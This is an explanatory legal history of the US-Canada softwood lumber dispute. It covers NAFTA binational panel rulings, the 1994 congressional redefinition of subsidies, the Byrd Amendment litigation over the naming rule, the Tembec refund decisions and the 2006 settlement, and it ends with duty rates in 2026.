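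Wilkey blamed the design of the system. Panelists who specialize in trade law see little reason to defer to the specialists at Commerce, and Canadian panelists have seldom had much practice applying American rules on deference. Temporary panels also don't have to deal with the effects of their rulings in later cases, as a permanent court does. Wilkey predicted that the panels would develop a separate version of US law for Canada and Mexico, while the courts kept the old version for everyone else.

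Wilkey also had a good point about the panel's last order, which all but told Commerce what its new decision must be. Jean Anderson, the chief US negotiator of the panel system, had told Congress in 1988 that panels would not do this. By the time of the order, Anderson was representing Canada in the case.

Wilkey's evidence of a national divide was weaker. He noted that all six Canadian votes in the first three challenges had gone against Commerce. But the committee in the second challenge, which concerned live pigs, was unanimous, so at least one American had voted the same way. Both American panelists in the lumber case had also supported the market-distortion requirement in May 1993. *Daewoo* does little to explain why they changed their minds, since Wilkey agreed that it contained nothing new and said it had only made them aware of what the law already was.

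The disclosure complaint seems to have had less substance. The undisclosed relationships mostly involved other lawyers at the panelists' firms and work unrelated to the lumber case. One panelist had advised the Canadian government on competition law in an airline merger. The US producers raised their concerns roughly two weeks after they lost the second panel decision. Morgan thought that both panelists should have disclosed more but that the omissions were not serious enough to matter. Wilkey would have replaced both panelists, because a government cannot use its right to reject a panelist if it does not know about the panelist's connections.

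### Who got the refunds, and why

Commerce revoked the duty order on August 16, 1994. Canada's trade minister, Roy MacLaren, expected the United States to return about C$800 million (roughly US$576 million) in deposits, according to the Los Angeles Times. But the ruling alone produced only part of that money. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Certain Softwood Lumber from Canada* (1995) shows that the August order refunded only deposits made since March 17, 1994, which Commerce treated as the date the panel's decision took effect.

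That left two years of earlier deposits. Commerce had begun an annual review of the duties for the first of those years, and 190 companies had asked for individual reviews. In principle, Commerce could still have set final duties for a period before the revocation, using findings that the panel had rejected.

The governments settled the matter on December 15, 1994. They agreed to hold talks on the lumber trade, and Commerce gave up its remaining claims to the duties. The US producers agreed to withdraw their constitutional suit. That day, MacLaren told the Canadian parliament that this removed the "final obstacle" and that Commerce would begin returning about C$800 million plus interest within days (openparliament.ca, 1994).

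The panel's ruling clearly helped Canada, which would have had little claim to the older deposits if it had lost. But Canadian companies recovered most of two years' deposits through a political settlement, and Canada's concessions included agreeing to discuss the trade that the panel had just freed from duties.

### What Congress changed

President Clinton signed the Uruguay Round Agreements Act on December 8, 1994, a week before the lumber settlement. The Act implemented the agreements that created the WTO, and it included a new definition of a subsidy. Under section 771(5)(C) of the amended duty law, Commerce need not consider a subsidy's effect when deciding whether one exists.

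The administration explained the Act in an official statement that US courts treat as an authoritative guide to its meaning. In the part on subsidies, the International Trade Administration's *WTO Statement of Administrative Action (Subsidies and Countervailing Measures)*, the administration wrote that a three-member majority in the lumber case had misread *Georgetown Steel*, which in its view meant only that Commerce could not apply the subsidy law to nonmarket economies. It wanted to make clear that Commerce need not consider whether a government practice had any effect on a product's price or output. It did not mention that in May 1993 all five panelists, including both Americans, had required Commerce to do so.

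The administration acknowledged that the panel's decision would not bind anyone in future cases. It still wanted the correction, which suggests it thought later panels might find the reasoning persuasive.

The Act also changed the test for whether a subsidy is specific, and it introduced several other rules that mattered for lumber:

| Question | Panel in 1993 | Law from 1995 |
| --- | --- | --- |
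| Must Commerce consider effects on the market? | Yes | No |
| Must Commerce weigh all four factors before finding a subsidy specific? | Yes | No, one can be enough |
| How does Commerce judge a price charged by a government? | By whether it is "preferential" | By whether it is "adequate" under market conditions in that country |
| Can log export limits be a subsidy? | Yes, if specific and if they lower log prices | Only if they also meet a new definition of government support |

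Congress kept the four-factor test but weakened it. The new list dropped whether the government had limited access to the program, and it split dominant use and disproportionate benefits into separate factors. The administration said that Commerce should still seek information on every factor, which is close to the panel's view. But the Act requires Commerce to find a subsidy specific if one or more of the factors is present. A small number of users can therefore be enough to make a subsidy specific, as Commerce had argued in the lumber case.

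Commerce must also consider how diverse the economy is and how long the program has existed. Neither factor would have helped Canada much, since its economy is large and varied and stumpage was an old system. The official statement added that it does not matter if a product's nature limits its use to a few industries. This ruled out another possible defense of stumpage, that only certain industries have much use for standing timber.

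Section 234 of the Act met the requirement to name Canada. As reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Title 19—Customs Duties*, it cites Article 1902 of NAFTA and applies the changes to both Canada and Mexico. Later binational panels would therefore have to use the new definition and could no longer send a decision back to Commerce for ignoring effects on the market, although Commerce could still consider them.

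### Did the Act overturn the ruling?

There is good evidence that Congress wanted to correct the panel. In November 1993, as Congress was preparing to approve NAFTA, committees in both houses criticized the first lumber decision. The Senate report said that US law had never required a test of market effects, and that one factor could be enough to show that a subsidy was specific. The House report went further and said that if an extraordinary challenge failed to fix the problem, the committee expected the administration to follow NAFTA's notice and consultation rules "in supporting legislation to correct the problem". The reports came a month before the panel's second decision and five months before governments signed the WTO agreements.

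The new WTO agreement did not explicitly require section 771(5)(C). It defines a subsidy as a financial contribution by a government that gives the recipient a benefit, but does not specify whether investigators must consider effects on output or prices. It lists factors for deciding whether a subsidy is specific, but does not state that a single factor is always enough. The administration described its changes as "either required or appropriate", so the agreement may not have required all of them.

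However, the WTO definition would probably have undermined the panel's approach even without section 771(5)(C). Under the agreement, a government confers a benefit when it sells goods for too little compared with market conditions, whether or not the buyer then produces more. A stumpage fee of $10 for timber with a market price of $30 would give the sawmill a benefit of $20, even if it would have cut the same trees at the market price.

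The Act also covered imports from every country, and some of its provisions helped foreign exporters. It protected certain research, regional and environmental subsidies from duties, for example, and extended the requirement to prove injury to all WTO members. Congress responded to a June 1994 ruling by the US trade court much as it had to the panel's. The court had ruled that a subsidy no longer counted once a private buyer had paid full market value for the subsidized company. The Act provided that such a sale does not automatically cancel the subsidy.

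Congress deliberately overturned the panel's legal reasoning for future cases, using an Act it had to pass anyway. In doing so, it probably sped up or made certain a change that the WTO definition would have brought about regardless. But it did not overturn the result for lumber that had already crossed the border. Commerce had revoked the order months before the Act became law, and it returned the older deposits afterward.

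The administration presented most of these changes as clarifications of what US law had always meant. This was legally useful, because if Congress had needed to change the law to remove the market-distortion test, the panel might have been right to find the test in the old version.

### The review that Canada did not seek

Canada could have asked for a new panel under NAFTA's clause on reviewing amendments, but no government appears to have used that clause.

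The clause did not clearly apply to this case. Its reference to amendments that overturn a prior panel decision covers decisions under NAFTA's own Article 1904, but the lumber panel had worked under Article 1904 of the 1988 agreement. Canada could have argued that NAFTA continued the earlier system, and the United States could have answered that the clause did not mention the earlier panels.

A second question is what it means to overturn a decision. If a panel's decision is only the result in one case, a law that governs later imports does not overturn it, and the clause covers little besides retroactive laws. If the decision includes the legal reasoning, section 771(5)(C) is about as clear an example of overturning one as could be expected, because the administration named the case and said that the panel was wrong.

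Neither question was decisive, because Canada would still have had to show a violation of international trade rules or NAFTA's purpose. Its case on market effects would have been weak, because the WTO agreement does not require investigators to measure them. Its argument about the one-factor test for specificity was stronger, but even winning that argument might not have kept duties off Canadian lumber.

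Canada also had a sensible reason to wait before formally complaining about the Act. It was about to recover C$800 million through a settlement that depended on the US government's goodwill and the withdrawal of the producers' lawsuit, and a complaint could have put both at risk. It is uncertain whether this influenced the Canadian government.

### Export limits and the WTO ruling of 2001

Canada accepted limits on its lumber exports less than two years after its victory. The talks that began with the refund settlement led to a 1996 agreement that restricted those exports until March 31, 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Softwood Lumber Imports from Canada*.

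The amendment probably weakened Canada's position in those talks. If US producers had filed a new petition, Canada could no longer have relied on the two arguments about stumpage that had won the last case. But the amendment doesn't fully explain why Canada made a deal. Canada had also accepted an export tax in 1986, before the panel system existed and before Commerce had made a final decision. A government may prefer a deal to years of litigation even when it expects to win, and an export tax at least keeps the money in Canada.

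The new definition also gave Canada a new argument that log export limits are not a subsidy. The old statute did not fully define a subsidy, and the panel had let Commerce count the limits as one. The new definition requires a financial contribution, which a government can make itself or "entrust or direct" a private body to make. When British Columbia restricts log exports, it does not give sawmills money or sell them logs. Private owners sell the logs, perhaps at a lower price because they have fewer buyers.

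The administration had tried to protect its position on this point by saying in its official statement that Commerce should interpret "entrusts or directs" broadly. It cited the lumber case and an earlier case on Argentine leather as examples of export limits that had led directly to lower input costs, and said Commerce could continue to impose duties on such practices case by case.

Canada challenged this approach at the WTO in case DS194. In June 2001 the panel agreed with Canada's reading of the definition. A government that restricts exports may cause producers to sell more at home, but it has not entrusted or directed them to supply anyone, so the restriction is not a financial contribution. However, the panel also found that the US statute and the official statement did not require Commerce to treat export limits as subsidies, so they did not in themselves violate the agreement.

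The WTO panel therefore recommended no change to US law. The 1996 agreement had expired that March, and US producers had filed new petitions, so Commerce would soon have to decide again how to treat Canadian lumber.

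## The Byrd Amendment: a law that did not name Canada

The Continued Dumping and Subsidy Offset Act of 2000, usually called the Byrd Amendment after Senator Robert Byrd, passed in October 2000. It directed customs to pay antidumping and countervailing duties to the US companies that had supported the complaints that led to them. When US lumber producers filed their new petitions in 2001, they therefore stood to receive the duties as well as protection from Canadian competitors. The Act did not mention Canada or Mexico, and Canadian exporters used that omission to win a ruling that it did not apply to their goods.

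### Who received the duties

Before the Act, duties went into the Treasury's general fund. The U.S. Court of International Trade's *Canadian Lumber Trade Alliance v. United States* (2006) explains that under the Act, customs kept a separate account for each duty order and divided the money among eligible companies every year. A company qualified if it had supported the petition and still made the product. It could claim for spending on equipment, materials, employee health benefits and other business costs. A US sawmill that had stayed neutral got nothing, even if imports had hurt it just as much.

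Customs could pay out only final duties, not deposits, so the payments from Canadian goods started small. The court case covered three products:

| Duties on Canadian goods paid to US recipients | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softwood lumber | $73,422 | $5,378,613 | $3,278,700 |
| Magnesium | $7,788 | $63,406 | $25,486 |
| Hard red spring wheat | – | – | $127,644 |

The total was about $9 million, nearly all of it from lumber, and more than 100 US lumber producers shared the money each year. But in October 2005 customs was holding about $4.19 billion in deposits on Canadian lumber. If those deposits had become final duties, US producers could have claimed them too.

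The NAFTA Arbitral Tribunal's *Decision on Preliminary Question* (2006) recounts that the Act appeared in neither the House nor the Senate version of a farm spending bill. Negotiators added it on October 6, 2000, while reconciling the two versions. Both chambers approved the result within two weeks, and President Clinton signed it on October 28. The United States neither notified Canada and Mexico in writing nor consulted them, although Article 1902 of NAFTA required both.

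### How the naming rule became US law

Article 1902 also required a duty-law amendment to name any NAFTA country it applied to. An exporter could not sue over a breach of the treaty, because Congress had reserved such suits for the US government. But when Congress approved NAFTA in 1993, it wrote the naming rule into section 408 of the NAFTA Implementation Act. Under that section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Treatment of amendments to antidumping and countervailing duty law*, later amendments to the duty statutes, or to the laws on how courts review duty decisions, apply to goods from a NAFTA country "only to the extent specified in the amendment".

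Congress left the treaty's other conditions out of section 408. An exporter could therefore ask a US judge whether an amendment named Canada, but could not use section 408 to argue that Canada had received no warning or that the amendment violated WTO rules.

### Who could sue

In April 2005, Canadian lumber associations, the magnesium producer Norsk Hydro Canada, the Canadian Wheat Board and the Canadian government sued in the Court of International Trade. They wanted the court to stop the payments, and most also wanted customs to recover money it had already paid. Several US companies joined the case on the US government's side, as did the lumber coalition that had challenged the binational panels in 1994.

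US courts hear a case only if the challenged action has harmed the party suing or is likely to. The US government argued the exporters had to link particular payments to lost sales or market share. After a two-day hearing with competing expert witnesses, Judge Donald Pogue accepted a simpler argument, that giving money to a company's direct competitors will probably hurt it. This seems reasonable because the payments were small compared with the markets, and their effects would have been almost impossible to trace.

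The Wheat Board had a less obvious claim. The only US recipient of the wheat duties, the North Dakota Wheat Commission, did not sell wheat. It promoted the state's wheat and paid for research that Canadian farmers could also use, and it had not yet spent any of the duty money. But the commission's promotion had helped US wheat win back export sales from Canadian wheat, and its administrator testified that it was saving the money because of the lawsuit. In *Canadian Lumber Trade Alliance v. United States*, decided in February 2008, three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit agreed that the Wheat Board could sue.

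The Canadian government could not sue. Pogue dismissed its claim because it had already sought and won a remedy at the WTO. The appeals court rejected that reason, since the WTO case was about international agreements and this one was about a US statute, but it still dismissed the claim. Canada had chosen not to rely on the harm to its exporters, so it had to show that the payments harmed the government itself. It argued that it had lost the benefit of section 408 and compared itself to US states and Native American tribes, which courts can treat more leniently on this point. The judges replied that Canada, unlike a US state, had never given up its power to negotiate with the United States or defend itself, and that it had not identified any loss of its own.

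This result was odd because Canada had negotiated the naming rule in a treaty, but the US courts would enforce it only for the exporters.

### What the courts decided

The US companies first argued that the ban on private suits under NAFTA also covered section 408, because Congress had passed both in the same act. Both courts disagreed. The ban covered suits based on the treaty or on Congress's approval of it, while section 408 was an ordinary US law.

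Pogue described section 408 as a "magic words" rule. It applied if Congress had amended one of the listed laws after NAFTA took effect, an agency was applying the amendment to goods from Canada or Mexico, and the amendment did not mention that country. The Byrd Amendment met all three conditions because it had added a new section to the main duty statute, customs was using it to pay out duties on Canadian goods, and it did not mention Canada.

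The US side had three main replies:

- **The Act applied to money, not goods.** The courts answered that duty laws exist to influence the market for goods. The words "apply to goods" in section 408 only identified which imports were exempt.
- **Congress had overridden section 408 by staying silent.** The appeals court presumed that Congress knew about its own earlier law. Congress had named Canada and Mexico in its 1994 amendments, so it knew what to write.
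- **Congress may spend the government's money as it likes.** The appeals court accepted this but said that the exporters were not challenging that power. They were asking what Congress had decided in the two statutes.

In July 2006 Pogue declared that the Act did not apply to goods from Canada or Mexico and ordered customs to stop the payments from duties on the three Canadian products. He did not order customs to recover earlier payments, and the exporters did not appeal that part of the decision.

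By the time the appeals court ruled, most of the dispute was over. The United States and Canada had signed a new lumber agreement in September 2006, and the United States had revoked the lumber orders and refunded the deposits it still held. Norsk Hydro had decided to close its only Canadian magnesium plant, so it would no longer compete with US producers. The judges dismissed the lumber and magnesium claims as moot, meaning there was no live dispute left to decide. The Wheat Board's claim survived because the North Dakota commission could still have received up to $180,000.

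The U.S. Court of International Trade's *Amended Judgment* (2008) therefore bars payments only from the wheat duties but keeps the declaration covering all goods from Canada and Mexico. Far more money had been at stake in the lumber deposits. Pogue's ruling took away the US producers' claim to those deposits two months before the governments signed the lumber agreement, although it is hard to tell whether this affected the terms.

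### The WTO case and the repeal

Canada, Mexico and nine other WTO members had meanwhile challenged the Act in cases DS217 and DS234. WTO rules allow only certain responses to dumping, such as duties and agreements with exporters to raise their prices, and they limit responses to subsidies in a similar way. In January 2003 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that paying the duties to the exporters' competitors was an additional action against dumping and subsidies that the rules did not permit. *WTO Dispute Settlement* (Grimmett 2006), a Congressional Research Service report, traces the dispute.

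An earlier panel had also concluded that the payments undermined the WTO requirement that a petition have enough industry support, because they gave US companies a financial reason to support petitions. The Appellate Body reversed that conclusion. It also dropped the panel's recommendation to repeal the Act and told the United States only to bring the Act into line with WTO rules.

The United States missed its deadline of December 27, 2003. The administration had proposed repeal, arguing that companies protected by duties already benefited from higher import prices. But 70 senators wrote to the president asking him to seek a WTO right to make such payments before trying to change the law, and Congress told the administration three times to negotiate for that right.

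In August 2004, arbitrators authorized eight of the complaining members to retaliate. Each could restrict US trade worth up to 72% of the latest year's payments from duties on its goods. Canada's limit, based on the 2004 lumber payments, was about $3.9 million. In May 2005, Canada put a 15% surtax on US live pigs, cigarettes, oysters and some fish, and the European Union also began to retaliate. Mexico followed in August with $20.9 million in tariffs, and Japan in September with measures it capped at $52 million.

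President Bush signed the repeal on February 8, 2006, but under its terms Customs would still pay out duties on goods that entered before October 1, 2007. Some of that money could reach companies years later, once Commerce had set the final duties. Grimmett reports that the countries imposing sanctions planned to keep them in place for as long as the payments continued.

The WTO case led to a repeal that covered imports from every country, though the administration had its own reasons for wanting one. The repeal came three years after the ruling, and payments from Canadian lumber rose sharply in the meantime. The US lawsuit helped only Canada and Mexico, but it produced an order against the payments in less than 15 months. It also exempted the two countries' goods from the transition that Congress had just written into the repeal.

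### Did the missing notice matter?

A third case tested the treaty's notice rule. Two Canadian lumber companies, Canfor and Terminal Forest Products, brought claims against the United States under NAFTA's investment chapter, which let foreign investors seek damages from a government. Canfor asked for at least $250 million and Terminal for at least $90 million, mostly over the lumber duties. Under NAFTA, only the chapter on duty disputes could impose obligations concerning a country's duty law. The arbitrators therefore had to decide whether the Byrd Amendment was part of US duty law.

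The companies argued that it was not, because the United States had ignored the conditions for amending that law. In the U.S. Department of State's *Response of Respondent United States of America to the Tribunal's Additional Questions* (2006), the United States admitted that it had not given written notice but called this "harmless", since Canada had already complained about the bill to Congress and the US trade representative. Canada, Japan and the European Commission had also written to President Clinton on October 25, 2000, urging a veto. A week after the *Response*, the department's *Reply of Respondent United States of America to Claimants' Response* (2006) added that the lack of notice had "caused no conceivable harm to Canada".

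The NAFTA Arbitral Tribunal rejected this defense in June 2006. The letter to Clinton had concerned WTO rules, and the US argument about what Canada knew did not cover Mexico. By giving notice, a government also tells the other country that it considers the bill an amendment to its duty law, and press reports cannot establish this. The tribunal said that if Congress had moved too fast for notice, the president should have delayed signing. It concluded that an amendment passed without notice did not become "duty law" under the exclusion. It dismissed the companies' other claims but allowed those about the Byrd Amendment to proceed, without deciding their merits.

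The arbitrators also relied on the United States' statement to the WTO that the Act was a payment program that had "nothing to do" with administering the duty laws. The Canadian side was no more consistent, since Canada had told the WTO that the Act was an integral part of US duty law, while the Canadian companies now said that it was not duty law under NAFTA.

The tribunal was right that Canada's knowledge of the bill did not amount to notice, but its remedy is harder to defend. The treaty did not specify a penalty for failing to give notice. The United States pointed out that the tribunal's reading could also weaken NAFTA's procedure for reviewing amendments. That procedure applied only to amendments to duty statutes, so if an amendment that broke the conditions was no longer part of the duty statute, a panel might have nothing to review. The tribunal's answer, that governments must act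 in good faith and that a country could request a review even without notice, does not fully resolve the problem.

Neither Canada nor Mexico had asked for such a review, and the tribunal did not know why. The WTO ruling would have given them a strong case, because an amendment had to comply with WTO rules. But the WTO had already authorized retaliation, so they may have had little to gain from a second finding.

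### How much protection a naming rule gives

The United States broke both the naming rule and the notice rule when it passed the Byrd Amendment and applied it to Canadian goods. The naming rule had much more effect because Congress had made it part of US law and a court could order customs to obey it. It was also easy to apply, since Pogue only had to decide whether the Act mentioned Canada or Mexico, not whether the payments were fair or violated WTO rules.

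Congress could have avoided the lawsuit by adding a sentence to the Byrd Amendment. When it rejected the lumber panel's reasoning in 1994, and when it amended the duty laws again in June 2015, it wrote that the amendments "shall apply with respect to goods from Canada and Mexico". If the Byrd Amendment had included those words, the exporters would have had no case under section 408, although the Act would still have violated WTO rules.

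Senate support for the Act suggests that Congress might well have agreed to name Canada if anyone had raised the issue. The naming rule therefore seems most useful against a law that Congress passes in a hurry or without thinking about neighboring countries. Congress never had to decide how to respond to losing in court, because it had already voted for repeal two months before Pogue's first ruling.

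The appeals court also described how Congress could have avoided the rule without naming Canada. Section 408 covers only amendments to particular statutes. The judges wrote that if Congress had helped the same US companies through a separate spending law, the Wheat Board might have had no way to challenge the payments.

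## Softwood lumber since 2002: keeping duties by another legal route

The United States kept collecting duties on Canadian lumber for two years after a binational panel made the US International Trade Commission (ITC) withdraw the finding that justified them. Congress did not have to amend the law, because the US trade representative used a 1994 statute to get a second finding from the ITC. The government argued that this finding replaced the panel's result.

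### The duties of 2002

US producers filed new petitions on April 2, 2001, two days after the 1996 export agreement expired. Settlement talks collapsed in March 2002, and Commerce issued its final findings the next day. According to the Congressional Research Service, the corrected rates were 18.79% for subsidies and, for most companies, 8.43% for dumping. On May 22, customs began collecting deposits that averaged 27%.

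The ITC had voted 4–0 that Canadian lumber threatened to injure US producers, but it did not find that the imports had already injured them. A threat finding is a prediction, so the ITC needed evidence about what would happen if the United States imposed no duties.

Canada and its lumber companies challenged the forecast before a NAFTA panel, and Canada also challenged it at the WTO. They disputed Commerce's subsidy and dumping findings too, but the injury case mattered most because both duties depended on it.

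### Three remands and a protest

The panel issued its first decision on September 5, 2003, finding that the ITC lacked substantial evidence of a threat. It gave the ITC 100 days to respond and told it to consider, among other things, whether something other than the imports might be contributing to any threat. In December the ITC gave a longer explanation and again found a threat.

In April 2004 the panel accepted some of the new explanations, rejected others and gave the ITC 21 days to try again. The ITC first counted those days from the decision's release on April 29, but the panel had signed it on April 19. A complaint that one panelist, Louis Mastriani, was biased had delayed the release. When the ITC realized its mistake, it asked for 73 more days and for permission to collect new evidence. The panel refused to let it reopen the record and extended the deadline only to June 10, when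 the ITC found a threat for the third time.

On August 31 the panel concluded that the ITC had offered no new evidence or analysis on the disputed points. This time it told the ITC to find no threat, and gave it 10 days. The ITC did so under protest on September 10, with its chairman dissenting, and the panel approved the result in October.

The United States then asked for an extraordinary challenge committee, objecting to the short deadlines, the closed record, the panel's use of the substantial evidence test, and the order to find no threat. It also objected to Mastriani, who had represented a client in another case that raised one of the same issues. The committee unanimously rejected the challenge on August 10, 2005.

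To challenge the panel's decision to close the record, the United States relied on *Nippon Steel*, a 2003 case in which the appeals court for trade cases had said that only the ITC could decide whether to reopen its record. The committee replied that the remark was not needed to decide that case and that the parties had apparently not argued the point fully. A lawyer for the US lumber coalition had also conceded that a panel could sometimes order the ITC to reconsider on the existing evidence. The panel therefore had not broken US law clearly enough for the challenge to succeed.

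Another part of *Nippon Steel* was more awkward for Canada because the appeals court said the trade court should have sent the case back once more instead of ordering the ITC to find no injury. The binational panel gave a very similar order a year later. The United States could reasonably argue that an appeals court would have stopped the panel, although the trade court, unlike the panel, had also made its own findings about witnesses and causes. The challenge committee decided only whether the panel had chosen the right standard and followed the method a US court would use, not whether the evidence supported a threat of injury.

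US courts, like binational panels, can remand a case repeatedly. McLoone (2026) reports in *Trade Court OKs Canadian Softwood Duty After 4 Remands* that a US court remanded the subsidy rate for two Canadian lumber producers to Commerce four times before approving it.

### How a WTO victory gave the ITC another chance

Canada won its WTO case in March 2004. The panel faulted both the ITC's forecast and its reasoning about what would cause the injury, and the United States did not appeal.

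Section 129 of the Uruguay Round Agreements Act, the same 1994 law that redefined a subsidy, gives the government a procedure for responding to a WTO ruling against US duties. When the ruling concerns the ITC, the steps are:

1. The trade representative asks the ITC whether US law allows it to act consistently with the ruling.
2. If most commissioners say yes, the trade representative consults two congressional committees and may request a new finding.
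3. The ITC has 120 days to make the finding, and it may gather new evidence.
4. If the new finding no longer supports a duty order, the trade representative consults Congress again and may tell Commerce to revoke all or part of the order.

Robert Zoellick, the trade representative, began this process in June 2004, while the ITC was still responding to the binational panel. The ITC reopened its record, which the panel had just forbidden it to do in the other case. On November 24, 11 weeks after finding no threat, the ITC again found a threat, with one dissent. The United States filed its challenge to the panel the same day.

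In December, Zoellick told Commerce to amend the 2002 duty orders to reflect the new finding, and Customs kept collecting deposits. Canada argued that the panel's decision required the United States to end the orders. The United States replied that the newer finding had superseded the older one.

The US position had some basis, because a panel decision binds only the "particular matter" before it, and this panel had reviewed one finding on one set of evidence. A different record can support a different answer. But Commerce described the new finding in its notice as affirming the ITC's original determination, which makes it hard to treat as a separate matter. The US argument also had the strange consequence that Canada would have been better off if it had never brought its successful WTO case, because Section 129 applies only after the United States loses at the WTO.

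No review of the second finding reached a final result. Canadian parties asked for another binational panel, but that review was suspended in March 2005 pending the challenge committee's decision and had not resumed when the governments settled. Canada also returned to the WTO and asked for the right to retaliate by about C$4.25 billion. A WTO panel upheld the second finding in November 2005. The Appellate Body reversed that decision in April 2006 because the panel had not examined the ITC's work closely enough, but it had too few undisputed facts to decide the question itself.

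### The Tembec decisions

Tembec, a Canadian lumber company, had meanwhile sued in the Court of International Trade in January 2005. Other producers, the Canadian government and four provinces joined the case. They argued that Zoellick had no power to put the second finding into effect, and did not ask the court to decide whether Canadian lumber threatened American producers.

The U.S. Court of International Trade's unanimous three-judge decision in *Tembec, Inc. v. United States* (July 21, 2006) rests mainly on two verbs in section 129. The trade representative may tell Commerce to "revoke" a duty order after a new ITC finding, but to "implement" a new finding by Commerce itself.

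The judges thought Congress had chosen the words deliberately, because the agencies do different jobs. Commerce calculates a rate, so it may need to change an order even if the duties continue. The ITC answers yes or no, so if it answers yes a second time, the existing order stays as it was and there is nothing to implement.

The US side pointed to a paragraph of the section that refers to a duty order "no longer supported" by an earlier section 129 finding, which suggests that such a finding can support an order. The judges answered that a finding could do so even if there were no power to implement a new affirmative finding. If the ITC reversed its finding on some imports, Commerce would revoke part of the order, and the new finding would support the rest. The US side also cited a paragraph that requires the trade representative to consult Congress before an ITC finding "is implemented".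 The judges treated this as a rule about consultation that gave the trade representative no extra power.

The judges held that Zoellick's instruction was void and that no finding of injury supported the 2002 orders. Both sides appeared to accept that if the second finding had no effect, the finding the panel had ordered would control.

The judges' reading fits the text well, but their explanation of its purpose is less complete. A second affirmative finding changes nothing only if the first is still in force, and here the panel had already removed the first. Congress may never have considered that situation.

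The decision was also narrow. The judges did not hold that a panel's result always prevails over a later finding, so Congress could have reopened the route by giving the trade representative power to implement an ITC finding. They did not decide Tembec's broader argument that the duty orders had ceased to exist in November 2004, leaving Commerce nothing to amend. The trade representative could still order Commerce to implement new findings that Commerce itself had made. Commerce had used that part of section 129 in December 2004, when it responded to a WTO ruling on lumber subsidies by changing the rate from 18.79% to 18.62%.

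### Which deposits the ruling covered

The July decision did not settle how much money the United States had to return. The government accepted that, without the second finding, it would owe refunds on lumber that arrived after November 4, 2004, when the panel's decision took effect in US law. It claimed it could keep earlier deposits, which made up most of the total. Under a statute, goods that arrived on or before that date were to be charged duty according to the agency's original finding. Commerce had used a similar cutoff in 1994, when it revoked the previous lumber order.

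The U.S. Court of International Trade rejected this argument on October 13, 2006, in a second opinion also titled *Tembec, Inc. v. United States*. The United States had not yet set final duties on most of the earlier lumber, because companies had asked for annual reviews and then appealed the results. A neighboring provision kept the accounts for that lumber open during the appeals. The court held that customs had to settle the open accounts under the panel's final decision, and ordered it to refund the deposits with interest.

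This mattered because a panel case can take years. Under the government's reading, an exporter could prove that a duty had been unlawful from the start and still lose everything its importers had paid before the panel finished. The same problem later arose with wheat. Commerce revoked the wheat duties after a panel decision but concluded that it did not have to refund all of the deposits, and the Canadian Wheat Board sued in the U.S. Court of International Trade.

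The U.S. Court of International Trade issued its lumber judgment on October 13, one day after a settlement between the United States and Canada took effect. The United States asked the court to erase the judgment, and *Tembec, Inc. v. United States* (2007) granted that request in part. The court found that the dispute had still been live on October 13 because court orders in another lawsuit were blocking refunds on the first year's imports. Two weeks later, however, another panel of judges lifted those orders, and customs then issued the remaining refund instructions under the settlement. The court therefore canceled its judgment because it no longer had any practical effect. It refused to withdraw the October opinion, so the reasoning remained available for later cases.

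### What each side got in the settlement

The governments had announced a framework for the settlement in April 2006, signed the final version in September and brought it into force on October 12. Commerce revoked the duty orders back to May 2002. According to the Congressional Research Service, the deposits came to roughly $5 billion, which the agreement divided as follows:

| Recipient | Amount |
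| --- | --- |
| Importers that had paid the deposits | $4 billion or 80%, whichever was greater, plus interest |
| Members of the US lumber coalition | $500 million |
| United States Endowment for Forestry and Communities | $200 million |
| American Forest Foundation | $150 million |
| Habitat for Humanity International | $100 million |
| A joint council of the two countries' lumber industries | $50 million |

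The companies that had asked for the duties therefore received half a billion dollars of the proceeds, even though the Byrd Amendment no longer entitled them to duties collected on Canadian goods.

Canada also agreed to charge its own exporters whenever a benchmark lumber price fell below $355 per thousand board feet. The charge rose as the price fell, up to 15%, and exporters paid less if their region also accepted a limit on volume. Lumber from the Atlantic provinces and the northern territories was exempt. The charges cost exporters money from the start, because prices from July through September 2006 had been low enough to trigger the top rate.

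In return, Canada got a promise of no new duty cases while the agreement lasted. The agreement was to run for seven years, with an option for two more, but either country could leave after 18 months on six months' notice. A court victory could have ended the existing duties, but the US industry could then have filed another petition, as it had in 2001.

The settlement also ended most of the litigation, including a new constitutional challenge to the panel system that the US lumber coalition had filed in September 2005, shortly after the challenge committee's decision. The governments agreed to seek its dismissal, which the court granted in December 2006.

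### Did the panel win Canada its refund?

There is a good case that the panels influenced the settlement. If the panel had upheld the ITC in 2003, the 2002 finding would have remained in force and Canada would have had a much weaker claim to the deposits. The trade court based its refund order on the panel's decision. The timing also suggests that the panels had an influence, because the governments announced the settlement framework three months before the first *Tembec* ruling.

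By then Canada was close to winning the subsidy case as well. Another binational panel had accepted in 2003 that low timber fees were a subsidy under the 1994 definition but rejected Commerce's use of U.S. prices to measure them. After five remands, Commerce had cut the rate from 18.79% to 0.80%, too low to justify a duty. The panel approved the new rate in March 2006. The United States requested a challenge committee on April 27, as the settlement framework became public, and immediately suspended the request. Subsidy duties made up about 70% of the deposits customs was holding in late 2005, so the United States risked losing most of the money even if it won the injury case.

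Despite the panel's decision, the United States kept collecting deposits until the settlement took effect, almost two years after the panel had closed the injury case. It had said that even if it revoked the orders, it would not refund the duties without a negotiated settlement. The judges in the last *Tembec* decision also credited the agreement, rather than their own order, with getting the companies their refunds. In return for that agreement, Canada gave up about $1 billion of the deposits and accepted a new charge on its exports.

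Canada probably would not have recovered $4 billion without the panel rulings. The rulings did not force the United States to pay, but they strengthened Canada's position in a negotiation, much as the 1993 ruling had. Canada conceded more in 2006, when it gave up a fifth of the deposits and accepted export charges in the same deal. In 1994 it had expected to recover all of the deposits, and it accepted export limits only later.

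The effect of *Tembec* is harder to judge. The July ruling, issued before the governments signed the final text, removed the main US legal argument for keeping the duties. But the United States had appealed, and no appeals court ever decided whether the three judges were right.

### Lumber duties in 2026

The 2006 agreement had to end by October 2015, and the United States has charged new antidumping and countervailing duties since 2017. The U.S. Lumber Coalition (2026), an industry group that supports the duties, says Canadian producers paid $6.8 billion through 2024 and owed about $173 million more. That is well above the $5 billion at stake in 2006.

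On October 14, 2026, Commerce announced the final results of its seventh annual review, which covered lumber imported in 2024. The U.S. Lumber Coalition puts the combined rate at 24.75%, down from 35.16%. Some companies pay less, and The Motley Fool Canada's *The U.S. Just Cut Lumber Duties* (2026) reports that West Fraser Timber got the lowest combined rate of the producers Commerce named, at 20%. Canada asked two binational panels to review these decisions in November.

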